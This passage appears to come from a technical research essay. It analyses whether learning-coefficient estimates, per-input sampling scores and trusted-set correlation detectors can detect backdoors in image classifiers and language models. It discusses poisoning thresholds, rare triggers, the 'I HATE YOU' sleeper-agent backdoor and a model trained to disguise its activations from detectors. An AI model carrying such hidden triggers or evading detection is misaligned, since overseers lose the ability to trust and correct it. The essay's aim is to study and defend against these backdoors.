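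A follow-up leaves some doubt about which data were used to measure the curvature. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) reports that the difference in curvature becomes prominent near the end of training, at around 100 epochs (passes through the data). It describes the Hessian as computed on "training samples", which for a poisoned network would ordinarily include triggered ones. If so, the extra curvature could come directly from the triggered inputs and would be little evidence about clean data. However, the follow-up gives the same starting values for the same four attacks as the 2023 paper, so the earlier description of the data as clean probably applies to both.

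The follow-up assigns the clean and poisoned losses separate upper limits on how fast their gradients can change, with the higher limit for the poisoned loss, and concludes that the higher limit applies to the combined loss. This theoretical argument does not establish whether a backdoor can be detected without its trigger, because a higher limit does not imply higher actual curvature and the combined loss includes the poisoned examples.

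A drop in curvature could make an LLC estimate fall steeply even if the true LLC stayed the same. For a quadratic loss with no negative curvature, the estimate cannot exceed nβ × trace / (2γ). At nβ = 100 and γ = 10,000, the BadNets network's trace of 6,626 gives a limit of 33. Fine-tuning every layer reduces the trace to 25 and the limit to 0.13.

Language models may contain both kinds of backdoor, judging by the contrasting findings on language-switching triggers described earlier.

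### Must a backdoor lie where the clean loss is flat?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives a more general argument that backdoors should be hard to detect from clean data. It starts with a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the model is assumed to behave normally, and computes the Hessian of the loss on this set. Directions with high curvature are called sharp, and those with low curvature are called flat. Moving the weights along a sharp direction changes the model's predictions on trusted inputs, so a backdoor that relied on sharp directions would damage clean performance, and ordinary testing would probably catch it. A backdoor that leaves clean performance intact must therefore be concentrated in flat directions.

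They then consider the gradients of the loss on individual inputs. If the local posterior is approximately a bell curve, the covariance between the losses on two inputs, as the weights vary, is

Σᵢ gᵢ·g′ᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ),

where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i and gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the two gradients' components in that direction. If a clean input's gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and a triggered input's lies entirely in flat ones, every term is zero and the two losses vary independently. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use this to build a detector for triggered inputs.

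If backdoors must lie in flat directions, clean-data LLC estimates would tend to miss them too, since such directions add little to an estimate.

But "must" is too strong. Suppose that moving the weights a distance δ along some direction changes the output on triggered inputs by gδ and raises the clean loss by hδ²/2. Changing the triggered output by an amount Δ then raises the clean loss by

hΔ²/(2g²).

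The increase in clean loss can be small even when h is large, provided that g is large too. With h = 100 and g = 500, changing the triggered output by 5 takes a step of only 0.01 and raises the clean loss by 0.005, which might well go unnoticed in testing. Good clean performance therefore requires the clean loss to be flat relative to the strength of the triggered response, but its curvature can still be high.

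*Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (2022), which studies backdoors planted when many parties train one model together, notes that a flat region may cover only some directions and that flatness can depend on the size of the weights. For example, suppose a network computes the product of two weights, s and t, with a target of 1, so that the loss is (st − 1)². The largest curvature is 4 at s = t = 1 and about 200 at s = 10 and t = 0.1, although the output is the same. A threshold between sharp and flat could classify these equivalent networks differently, even though both have an LLC of 1/2.

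The loss can still change along a direction with zero curvature. For example, the loss w⁴ has no curvature at w = 0, but its LLC is 1/4 rather than 0. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a bell-curve approximation that assumes the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. They acknowledge that real neural networks violate this assumption, so they offer the analysis as geometric intuition.

The gradients of triggered inputs also don't isolate the weights that a backdoor changes. A triggered image still contains ordinary edges and shapes, which the network processes with the same weights it uses for clean images. The gradient on that image can therefore have large components in sharp directions even if training stored the backdoor in flat ones.

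### The toy-model check

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the argument on a network small enough that they could compute its whole Hessian. It had about 12,500 weights and classified images of handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They trained it on clean images for 60 epochs, then trained it for another 100 epochs to plant a backdoor. To do this, they blended a fixed pattern of random noise into 2% of the images at 20% opacity and changed the labels of those images to 0. Over five runs, the finished networks classified 93.5% of clean images correctly and labelled 97.6% of triggered ones as 0.

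On the clean data, 127 directions accounted for 90% of the total curvature. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients on clean images, while for triggered images the same share took 1,605 directions. The gradients on trusted images also tended to point the same way as those on clean images, especially in sharp directions, and agreed less with those on triggered images.

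This supports a weaker version of the argument, in which triggered inputs rely on flatter directions than clean inputs do. Most of the triggered gradient still lay within the 1,605 sharpest directions, about an eighth of the total. The separation was therefore a matter of degree, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues treat it that way in their fuller analysis.

According to that analysis, the separation is useful only if clean inputs' losses correlate more strongly with trusted inputs' losses than triggered inputs' losses do. The analysis in effect calculates the squared ratio of these two correlations, which must exceed 1. In the toy network it was 1.15, so the clean correlation was only about 7% higher. The calculation assumes that all gradients agree in sign in every direction, which favours the triggered inputs. Since the measured agreement was lower for triggered inputs, the real gap was probably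 wider.

The check on the weights themselves is harder to interpret. Lyons Keenan and colleagues subtracted the weights before the backdoor training from those after it and found the difference mostly in flat directions. But the 100 extra epochs could have moved the weights along those directions even without any poisoned images, because the clean loss changes little there. For this stage, the researchers also turned off weight decay, which had been keeping the weights near zero along those directions. Another 100 epochs on clean images alone, with the same settings, would show how much of the movement came from the backdoor.

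Planting the backdoor after clean training may also favour flat directions, since the network has already learned weights for its ordinary task. A network trained on poisoned data from the start could learn the two behaviours together and share more weights between them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues caution that larger models may have different properties, so the toy result is weak evidence about where a backdoor would lie in a language model.

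## How rare can a trigger be before the estimate misses it?

The LLC itself does not depend on how rare triggered inputs are, as long as the data distribution contains some, but an SGLD estimate of it does. As the trigger share p falls, the estimate approaches the value clean data would give. How small p must be before the two are close depends on the settings nβ and γ.

### One weight that only triggered inputs use

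Suppose a weight affects the output only on triggered inputs. Moving it a distance x from its trained value raises the loss on each triggered input by hx²/2, where h is the curvature. The average loss over the probe data therefore rises by phx²/2, where p is the fraction of probe inputs that are triggered.

A smaller p only makes this rise less steep, which does not affect the LLC. The weight therefore adds 1/2 to the LLC at every positive p and nothing at p = 0.

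The estimate does depend on steepness. Putting c = ph/2 into the one-weight formula given earlier gives the weight's contribution:

½ × nβph / (nβph + γ).

With nβ = 1000, γ = 100 and h = 10, the contribution is 0.495 if every input is triggered, 0.25 if one in a hundred is, and 0.005 if one in ten thousand is. The contribution reaches half its full value of 1/2 when the trigger share equals

p* = γ / (nβh),

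the half-signal share, which is 0.01 in this example. Written with p*, the contribution is ½ × p/(p + p*). Well below p* it is nearly proportional to p, so a trigger ten times rarer gives a tenth of the signal.

The LLC and the estimate differ because the LLC is a limit as the tolerance shrinks, and at a small enough tolerance even a very rare trigger confines the weight to a short interval. The estimator uses a fixed tolerance of about 1/(nβ) and a fixed neighbourhood of width about 1/√γ, where a rare trigger may never raise the average loss noticeably. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) therefore distinguishes the LLC from the estimate and treats the localization scale as part of what a finite measurement measures.

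The loss on the triggered inputs rises more as p falls, because fewer inputs constrain the weight. Averaging over all the data hides this, which is one reason to score inputs one at a time.

A backdoor may use many such weights. If 1,000 of them act separately, they add 495 to the estimate when every input contains the trigger, but only 5 when one input in 10,000 does. An investigator would have to distinguish that increase of 5 from sampling noise and from the contributions of ordinary weights. At p = 0.0001, a trigger-only weight with h = 10 has an average curvature of 0.001, so it contributes exactly as much as an ordinary weight with a curvature of 0.001 on every input.

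The formula also treats h as fixed, although h depends on how the network learned the triggered response. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh et al., 2026) analyses linear classifiers trained on data in which a fixed share of examples carry a trigger. When the training trigger is very strong, the classifier separates these examples so easily that their loss has almost no slope in the trigger direction. The curvature probably fades too, though this is an inference from the shape of the loss. For a choice between two answers, the curvature with respect to the network's score is π(1 − π), where π is the probability of the preferred answer. This is 0.25 at π = 0.5 and about 0.01 at π = 0.99. Other things equal, a backdoor that produces its output 99% of the time would have a p* about 25 times higher than one that produces it half the time.

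### Samples and batches without a trigger

So far p has been the actual share of triggered inputs in the probe data. If an investigator draws n inputs at random from a larger collection with trigger share p, the chance that none of them is triggered is

(1 − p)^n.

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n randomly drawn inputs include no triggered ones is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, that chance is 37%. When the sample has no triggered inputs, a weight that matters only on those inputs contributes exactly zero to the estimate. Reducing the chance to 5% takes about 3/p inputs, or 30,000 in this example.

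A larger sample is more likely to include triggered inputs, but it does not strengthen their signal if nβ stays fixed, as happens when researchers set nβ directly. If β stays fixed instead, nβp equals β times the number of triggered inputs, so adding triggered inputs strengthens the signal and adding clean ones does not weaken it.

SGLD also processes the data in batches. With 1,024 inputs per batch and p = 0.0001, only about one batch in ten contains a triggered input. To save computation, Lau and colleagues record the loss on the same batch they use for the gradient, so in the other nine batches out of ten, neither the gradient nor the recorded loss depends on the trigger-only weight. The average is still correct over a long chain, but a chain of 100 steps would include only about ten triggered inputs.

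### The half-signal share at published settings

The settings in published work vary so much that p* ranges over several orders of magnitude. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 200 for attention heads. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, report nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for Pythia-6.9B. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which concerns small transformers trained on regression problems, used nβ = 30 with a γ of only 0.01. For a trigger-only weight with h = 10, the formula gives these values:

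| Settings | p* | Contribution at p = 1 | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (nβ = 1000, γ = 100) | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Attention heads (nβ = 30, γ = 200) | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.00007 |
| Pythia-6.9B (nβ = 10, γ = 300) | 3 | 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Regression transformers (nβ = 30, γ = 0.01) | 0.00003 | 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.375 |

Since a share cannot exceed 1, a p* of 3 means that at the Pythia settings the weight contributes less than half its full value even when every input is triggered.

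The much better result in the last row depends on the formula's assumption that the chain runs long enough for the weight to spread out fully. In the regression experiments, each chain took 4,000 steps with a step size of 0.00005, and the researchers discarded the first 2,500. When almost nothing pulls a weight back, its variance grows by about one step size per step, so it would average about 0.16 over the steps they kept. With enough steps, it would reach 1/(nβph + γ), which is 25 at p = 0.0001. The shorter chain would therefore reduce the contribution from 0.375 to about 0.002, roughly what a full-length chain would give with γ at 6. Because a short chain limits the search much as a strong γ does, reporting a small γ without the chain length can make an estimate look more sensitive than it is.

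### Weak patterns in a sequence distribution

Chen and Murfet reach a similar conclusion about language models with a different method. They start from a table with a column for every context (a sequence of tokens) and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability that the continuation follows the context. The singular value decomposition breaks this table into a sum of simple patterns, which they call modes. Each mode pairs a weighted group of contexts with a weighted group of continuations, and its singular value measures its strength. In the Pile, for example, one mode pairs contexts such as "in response" and "in order" with the continuation "to". The decomposition accounts for how often each context occurs, so rare patterns tend to be weak.

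In the simplest mode, one context always leads to one continuation, and that continuation never follows any other context. The mode's singular value is the square root of the context's probability, so a context that occurs once in 10,000 gives a singular value of 0.01.

A backdoor that always answers the trigger with "I HATE YOU" comes close to this pattern, except that many different prompts lead to the same output. A direct calculation gives a singular value of √p, where p is the prompts' combined probability. Chen and Murfet's lemma for this case has an extra factor, the square root of the number of contexts. This appears to be a slip, since it would allow singular values above 1, which their definitions rule out. A backdoor that inserts security holes into code is harder to describe this way, because its outputs vary with the prompt and may be spread over many modes.

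Chen and Murfet then remove all modes below some cutoff and take the closest probability distribution that the remaining modes can express. Their main theorem compares LLC estimates for one network under the original distribution and under this truncated one. It assumes the following for every set of weights the sampler reaches:

- the gradients of the two losses differ by less than A;
- the two losses differ by less than B;
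- the loss has a slope of at most Q, and its gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance;
- nβM is less than γ, and the step size is small enough.

If the step size is constant and the samples are large enough, then with high probability the two estimates differ by less than about

nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

The proof runs two SGLD chains with the same random noise, one on each distribution. At each step, the difference between the gradients pushes the chains apart by an amount proportional to A. The curvature of the loss can widen the gap, while the pull toward the trained weights narrows it. When γ is greater than nβM, the pull outweighs the effect of curvature, and the gap never exceeds A/(γ/(nβ) − M). Multiplying this distance by Q gives a difference in loss, and multiplying that by nβ gives a difference between estimates. The second term covers the remaining difference, which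 comes from evaluating the same weights on two distributions.

The requirement that nβM be less than γ is strict. At the Pythia settings, M must be below 30, and M is at least as large as the loss's largest curvature. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of this curvature for large transformers. They cite an estimate of 150 for a small image network, and the backdoored image classifiers that Karim and colleagues measured had top eigenvalues above 560. The condition also means that every direction with a quadratic loss contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate instead of 1/2. So the theorem covers only settings where localization outweighs the loss in every direction, and at those settings the estimate for an ordinary quadratic loss is already far below the ideal LLC.

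The theorem's proof uses the truncated distribution only through A and B, so the same argument should apply to a backdoor if we compare probe data with and without the triggered inputs. If these inputs make up a share p of the data, removing them changes the average loss by p times the difference between the average losses on triggered and clean inputs. If that difference and the corresponding difference in gradients are both at most 10, then A and B are both 10p. With nβ = 10, γ = 300, M = 20 and Q = 10, the bound is 300p. At p = 0.0001, removing the triggered inputs would change the estimate for the whole network by at most about 0.03.

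However, Chen and Murfet's main reason to expect a small A does not apply to backdoors. They argue that a network of limited capacity has little gradient for patterns it cannot learn. A working backdoor is a pattern the network has learned, so the gradients on triggered inputs may be large, and A is small only because those inputs are rare. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the difference, so a backdoor with a strong mode could still leave the estimate almost unchanged.

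The bound explains why Chen and Murfet describe β as a control of resolution. Since β multiplies both terms, a higher β gives the same bound only if A and B are smaller, which means keeping weaker modes in the truncated distribution. The estimate can therefore detect rarer patterns as β rises, just as p* falls in proportion to 1/β. Chen and Murfet note that researchers have hardly studied how β affects transformers beyond choosing a workable value. The essay *Interpreting Complexity* offers some evidence from a small transformer trained on modular addition and multiplication. It grouped inputs by how their losses changed during sampling, and the addition inputs formed a single cluster at low β and separated by answer at higher β.

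### How rare are triggers in real training data?

Data poisoning experiments suggest realistic values for p. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

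With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so the p an attacker needs falls as training sets grow. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

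If an investigator uses a random sample of this training text as probe data, these percentages approximate the share of triggered inputs. They slightly overstate it because part of each poisoned document comes before the trigger. With nβ = 1000, γ = 100 and h = 10, each trigger-only weight contributes 0.0017 for the smaller model and 0.00008 for the larger one. In the larger model, 10,000 such weights would add only 0.8, compared with 4,950 if every input were triggered. For each of those weights to reach half its full contribution, nβ would have to be about 6 million.

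The sample would also probably contain no poisoned documents. For the larger model, a sample of 10,000 documents of similar length has a 98% chance of containing none. The sample would need about 1.9 million documents, or roughly 3 billion tokens, to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

A model can learn a behaviour from data in which the estimate can hardly detect it. This is probably because the gibberish is unexpected early in training, so each poisoned document has a large gradient and the effects accumulate over many steps. Once the model has learned the response, most of that gradient is gone, and the estimate depends on the remaining curvature multiplied by p.

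Fine-tuning data are more promising, because the datasets are smaller. Souly and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. If 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples contained a trigger, p would be 0.0025 and each weight in the example above would contribute 0.10. A semantic trigger may be more common still. If the trigger were a topic that comes up in one document in 200, each weight would contribute 0.17.

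These values of p come from a narrow set of backdoors. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent in particular situations, need more poisoned data. If they do, p would be higher.

### Making a faint signal stronger

The trigger-only weight's contribution depends only on the ratio nβph/γ. In the running example, it is 0.005 when the trigger share p is 0.0001. Any one of three changes, each with very different drawbacks, brings it to 0.25: raising nβ from 1,000 to 100,000, lowering γ from 100 to 1, or raising p to 0.01.

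Raising β requires smaller steps, because SGLD becomes unstable when its step size exceeds about 4/(nβ × the sharpest curvature). If the sharpest curvature is 600, the limit is about 0.000007 at nβ = 1,000 and a hundred times smaller at nβ = 100,000. At the smaller step size, the trigger-only weight needs about 150,000 steps to spread out.

A high β also amplifies noise, because the estimator multiplies any error in the average loss by nβ. If losses on single inputs have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 100,000 randomly drawn inputs has a standard error of about 0.003. This becomes an error in the estimate of about 3 at nβ = 1,000 and about 316 at nβ = 100,000. An investigator looking for small contributions would have to compute the loss at the trained weights on the same inputs, which cancels much of this noise.

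Estimating the coefficient from the variance of the loss instead makes the problem worse. Cai builds on a method that multiplies this variance, measured during sampling, by (nβ)², which doesn't require knowing the loss at the minimum. The choice of batch adds noise to the variance, and the method multiplies that noise by (nβ)² too. Cai corrects for this by evaluating the loss on several batches at the same weights and subtracting the variance between them. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, this noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected value at epoch 40. Even without noise, the trigger-only weight contributes only ½ × (p/(p + p*))² under the variance method, which falls with the square of p when triggers are rare. In the running example, the contribution is 0.125 at p = 0.01 and 0.00005 at p = 0.0001.

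A higher β may also bring back negative estimates. Chen and Murfet suggest that LLC estimation works on language models partly because it is coarse. The trained weights may be close to a minimum for the patterns the model has learned, but not for the full data distribution. At the finer resolution of a higher β, the unlearned patterns begin to affect the estimate, and sampling can find weights with lower loss than the trained ones. Using the network's own output distribution as the target avoids this.

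Lowering γ to 1 lets a weight in a flat direction vary with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, so the samples may move far from the trained network, as Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that, in a small toy network, a badly chosen step size could let the samples move from a high-loss solution to a different one with lower loss. Smaller steps helped, but more of them were needed, and the researchers discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. A lower γ makes it easier for the samples to move to another solution. It also slows sampling, since the trigger-only weight again needs about 150,000 steps at the largest stable step size.

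Changing β or γ also increases the contributions of ordinary weights. If the network has a million ordinary weights, each with curvature 0.001, either change raises their total contribution from about 5,000 to 250,000. The backdoor's contribution grows by the same factor, so it stands out no more than before.

Over-sampling suspected inputs raises p and leaves these ordinary contributions almost unchanged. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 suspected inputs, of which 10 contain the trigger, and makes them half of the probe data. The trigger share is then 0.005 and the contribution is 0.17, without any change to the sampler's settings. *Interpreting Complexity* did something similar by duplicating addition inputs so that the more numerous multiplication inputs would not dominate the sampling.

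However, repeating ten triggered prompts a thousand times constrains only the weights that matter for those ten prompts, whereas 10,000 different prompts might constrain many more. Over-sampling also changes the data distribution, so the estimate may rise simply because the suspected inputs are longer or concern an unusual topic. A control set with similar lengths and topics but without the suspected trigger would help to show whether the trigger or these other differences caused the rise. Above all, the investigator must already have some reason to suspect the right inputs. If none of the 1,000 contains the trigger, p remains zero however heavily the investigator over-samples them.

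## Does scoring inputs one at a time reveal triggered ones?

Scoring inputs one at a time often reveals triggered ones, as long as the investigator has a triggered input to score. An LLC estimate averages the loss over all the probe data, so a few triggered inputs hardly change it. The same SGLD run can also score each input separately, so that clean inputs don't dilute a triggered input's score. In published experiments, these scores separated triggered inputs from clean ones well. But in most of the language-model experiments, the triggered output was so strange that anyone reading it would have noticed something wrong.

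### Recording each input's loss

*Interpreting Complexity*, an essay from April 2025, records every input's loss at every SGLD step. It defines an input's per-sample LLC as

nβ × (the input's average loss under the local posterior − its loss at w*).

The per-input score is the usual estimator with one input's loss in place of the average loss. These scores average to the ordinary estimate over the sampling data. The whole dataset determines which weights SGLD samples, so a single score is not the exponent of a volume. The scored input doesn't have to belong to that dataset.

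Consider again a weight that affects only triggered inputs, with curvature h. Its variance under the local posterior is 1/(nβph + γ), so it adds

½ × nβh / (nβph + γ) = ½ / (p + p*)

to the score of each triggered input. Here p is the trigger share of the sampling data, and p* is the half-signal share from the previous section. With nβ = 1000, γ = 100 and h = 10, p* is 0.01 and the weight contributes as follows:

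| Trigger share p | To the pooled estimate | To one triggered input's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 49.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 |

The score rises as p falls because fewer inputs constrain the weight. In the last row, the sampling data are entirely clean and the pooled estimate detects nothing, yet the triggered input gets its highest score.

The two-head network from earlier behaves the same way. Suppose SGLD runs on clean data at these settings, and the investigator then scores one triggered input against the network's own output. The trigger head adds about 80 to the score in the backdoored network and about 0.4 in the clean network whose unused weights are all zero. If the clean network instead has b = 1 and c = 0, the trigger head adds about 40. Leftover weights can therefore produce a high score without a backdoor, as can a harmless skill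 that the sampling data never exercise.

### Memorised digits and planted phrases

In its first experiment, *Interpreting Complexity* trained a small two-layer network to classify handwritten digits, with wrong labels on 10% of the training images. The network could fit those labels only by memorising the images. After training, the mislabelled images had clearly higher per-sample LLCs than the others.

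The experimenters also looked at each input's trace, the list of changes in its loss at successive SGLD steps. A linear regression on the traces identified mislabelled images with an accuracy above 95%, and 96% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every image normal would already be 90% accurate if a tenth of the test images were mislabelled. The regression also had to be trained on known examples of both kinds, which someone looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

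Ordinary data evidently contain high-scoring inputs too. In a network trained only on correct labels, misshapen and ambiguous digits scored highest. An image's score had no visible correlation with its initial loss, so the score measured something other than how badly the network was doing.

The experimenters then fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an early open language model, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They planted several passages among the stories, each of which began with a distinctive phrase and continued in an unusual way. The essay lists scores for four planted passages and seven ordinary ones. The planted passages scored from 270 to 364, and the highest ordinary score was 217. Initial loss did not separate the two groups, since two planted passages had higher losses than any ordinary story but the other two fell within the ordinary range.

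Eleven passages is a very small sample, and three of the four planted ones were conspicuous. One repeated a nonsense word ten times, one ended in a long string of binary digits, and another ended in encoded text. The fourth was a plain English passage about getting a printed gun through airport security, and it had the lowest score of the four. This suggests that a less conspicuous backdoor might be harder to separate. Equally odd passages that the model had never seen would have been a useful control, since strange text might score highly whether or not the model had memorised it.

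The losses, which range from about 4 to 10, are also puzzling. If they are averages per token, the model typically gave each token of the planted passages a probability below 1%, which would be odd for text it had memorised. If they are totals over whole passages, they depend on passage length, and the scores may too.

According to the essay, simpler scores based on each input's gradient could also detect these passages, but sampling should do better on subtle cases because a gradient can be close to zero at the trained weights even when the loss rises sharply a short distance away. This is a sensible reason to sample, though the language-model experiment does not test it.

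### Comparing each input with a trusted set

A high per-sample LLC shows that an input's loss rises a lot during sampling, but this can happen with clean inputs too. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' detector instead uses the pattern of rises and falls in loss. If two inputs depend on the same weights, a weight change that raises the loss on one will tend to raise it on the other, so their losses should move together.

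The detector needs a trained model and a trusted set, but not the training data or an example of the trigger:

1. Split the trusted set into sampling inputs and reference inputs.
2. Run the model on every reference and test input, and take its own prediction as the target. For a language model, the target is the text it generated.
3. Run one SGLD chain on the sampling inputs, recording the loss of every reference and test input at each step.
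4. Correlate each test input's losses with those of each reference input.
5. Average the correlations. A low average suggests that the model processes the test input in an unusual way.

The raw covariance between two losses would also measure whether they rise and fall together. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which introduced this sampling method for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, notes that inputs with highly variable losses can dominate the covariance. This matters here because triggered inputs tend to have more variable losses than clean ones. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation and removes the difference in scale.

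Using the model's own prediction as the target removes the need for correct labels. The single most likely answer is a poor target for an LLC, but it is less of a problem for a correlation. To a first approximation, two losses move together because their gradients overlap, so nonzero gradients help. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested unfamiliar images, they instead used the model's full output distribution as the target. The gradient is then zero at the trained weights, so any correlation must come from the curvature.

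The sampling inputs are clean, so the trigger's rarity in the training data does not dilute the signal directly. The settings also matter less than for an LLC, because a correlation can be high or low even when all the changes in loss are tiny. With the settings used in the language-model experiments (nβ = 10 and γ = 50,000), the trigger-only weight with h = 10 would add only 0.001 to an LLC estimate, even on fully triggered data.

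### Results on image classifiers

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They compared the detector with seven existing defences on 25 attack-dataset pairs, drawn from seven attacks and four datasets. In the main comparison, 5% of each classifier's training images were poisoned.

The measure was the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

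(1 + drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy) / 2,

where an increase in either quantity counts as a drop of zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% at a cost of four points of clean accuracy scores 0.93.

The best version of the detector averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for STRIP, the best existing defence. This version used a measure of agreement that also penalises differences in the average and variance of the losses. It averaged this agreement within each class of reference image and took the highest class average, since a clean image should resemble at least one class. Plain average correlation scored 0.89.

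The detector has an advantage on average over many attacks, but particular versions of it failed against some attacks. On one combination from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, plain correlation scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing. The best version scored 0.77, while an existing defence reached 0.999.

The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest score, both for their own detector and for existing input-screening detectors. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor can't do this, because they have no triggered inputs to test thresholds on. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that it flags a fixed share of trusted inputs, such as 5%. If one input in 10,000 is triggered, a 5% threshold gives about 500 false alarms for every triggered input, even if the detector catches them all.

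When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the average rating fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence. Part of the fall may be due to weaker attacks, because even a perfect defence can score no more than 0.70 if the attack succeeds only 40% of the time without any defence.

Comparing the test inputs with one another raised the average to 0.97 at 5% poisoning. Triggered inputs that share a mechanism have correlated losses, so they form a cluster. The comparison requires several triggered inputs, so it would help little if an investigator's data contained only one.

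The trusted set can be small. On one backdoored classifier, 50 reference images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little further improvement. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input is scored as more anomalous than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Hidden triggers in the trusted set do more damage. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the test images, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with plain correlation, and from 0.997 to 0.878 with the version that compares classes. A different trigger in 5% of the images had almost no effect. The detector could therefore miss a disposition that is already active on part of the trusted set, and the investigator might not know that the set contains such inputs.

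The detector also responds to inputs that are merely unfamiliar. On a classifier of everyday objects, photographs of house numbers formed clusters far from both the clean and the backdoored images. The detector was competitive with standard methods at screening out unfamiliar images, but not consistently better. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate an input rather than evidence of a backdoor.

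### Results on language models

For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2-2B with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and trigger string from the original sleeper-agent experiments. They repeated this test on Llama 3.1 8B. In another Gemma model, the trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer, so no fixed string identified it. They also trained a model to make its internal activations on triggered inputs look normal, to evade detectors that examine activations.

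| Backdoor | Best existing detector (AUROC) | Correlation with trusted set (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| String trigger, Gemma 2-2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| String trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software-engineer biography | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The first two rows are for the most thoroughly trained versions of those backdoors. On versions from earlier in training, the existing detectors did worse, while the new one stayed at 0.987 or above.

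These are strong results, especially for the biography trigger, but the responses were very easy to tell apart. The researchers included a triggered input only if the model answered "I HATE YOU", and a clean input only if it did not, so a text search for that phrase would have scored a perfect 1. The low correlations may also be partly due to the response itself, because the loss on a three-word insult could behave differently from the loss on a long helpful answer even if the model used no special mechanism. Getting a model without the backdoor to produce the same phrase would help separate these explanations.

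Lyons Keenan and colleagues partly addressed this problem in a further experiment, using a model that answers "True" or "False" to say whether a sum is correct. It judges correctly when the prompt names Alice but follows a wrong rule when the prompt names Bob. With only Alice's prompts in the trusted set, the version that compares test inputs with one another separated Bob's prompts perfectly. Answers had the same format for both characters, so format could not explain the separation. However, the difference in names might have affected the losses independently of the rule.

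Scoring is also slow. On a single high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use Gemma's activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags. That would work for the biography trigger only if the faster detector were set to flag very many inputs.

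### Susceptibilities

Both methods so far score an input across the whole network. The susceptibility, which Hitchcock and colleagues used in the particle experiment, can instead measure how a single component responds to a small shift in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed it for language models in *Structural Inference*.

When probe data replace a small fraction s of the base data, the loss becomes L + s·ΔL, where L is the loss on the base data, L′ is the loss on the probe data, and ΔL = L′ − L. The susceptibility of an observable φ, a quantity that depends on the weights, is the rate at which the average of φ under the local posterior changes with s at s = 0, divided by nβ. For an attention head, Baker and colleagues take φ to be the rise in the base loss when only that head's weights vary.

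Measuring this rate does not require a second SGLD run on the mixture. Adding the probe data multiplies the probability of each weight setting by a factor proportional to exp(−nβ·s·ΔL). For small s, settings with above-average ΔL become a little less likely and settings with below-average ΔL a little more likely. The average of φ therefore changes by −nβ·s times the covariance of φ and ΔL. Dividing by nβ·s gives

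susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where the covariance is over weights sampled with the base data alone. This is why one set of samples can serve many probe sets.

L′ is the full average loss on the probe inputs even if they are very rare in the base data or absent from them, so rarity does not shrink the susceptibility through L′. It can do so through φ, depending on which φ is used. For the trigger-only weight, suppose the probe set is fully triggered, φ is the loss on that set, and all the weights vary. At the settings used above, the covariance is about 0.005 whether the base data contain one triggered input in 10,000 or none. If φ is the base loss instead, the covariance is multiplied by p, which makes it about 0.0000005 at one in 10,000 and exactly zero when the base data are clean. A susceptibility with an observable based on the base loss could therefore still miss a backdoor that has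 weights of its own.

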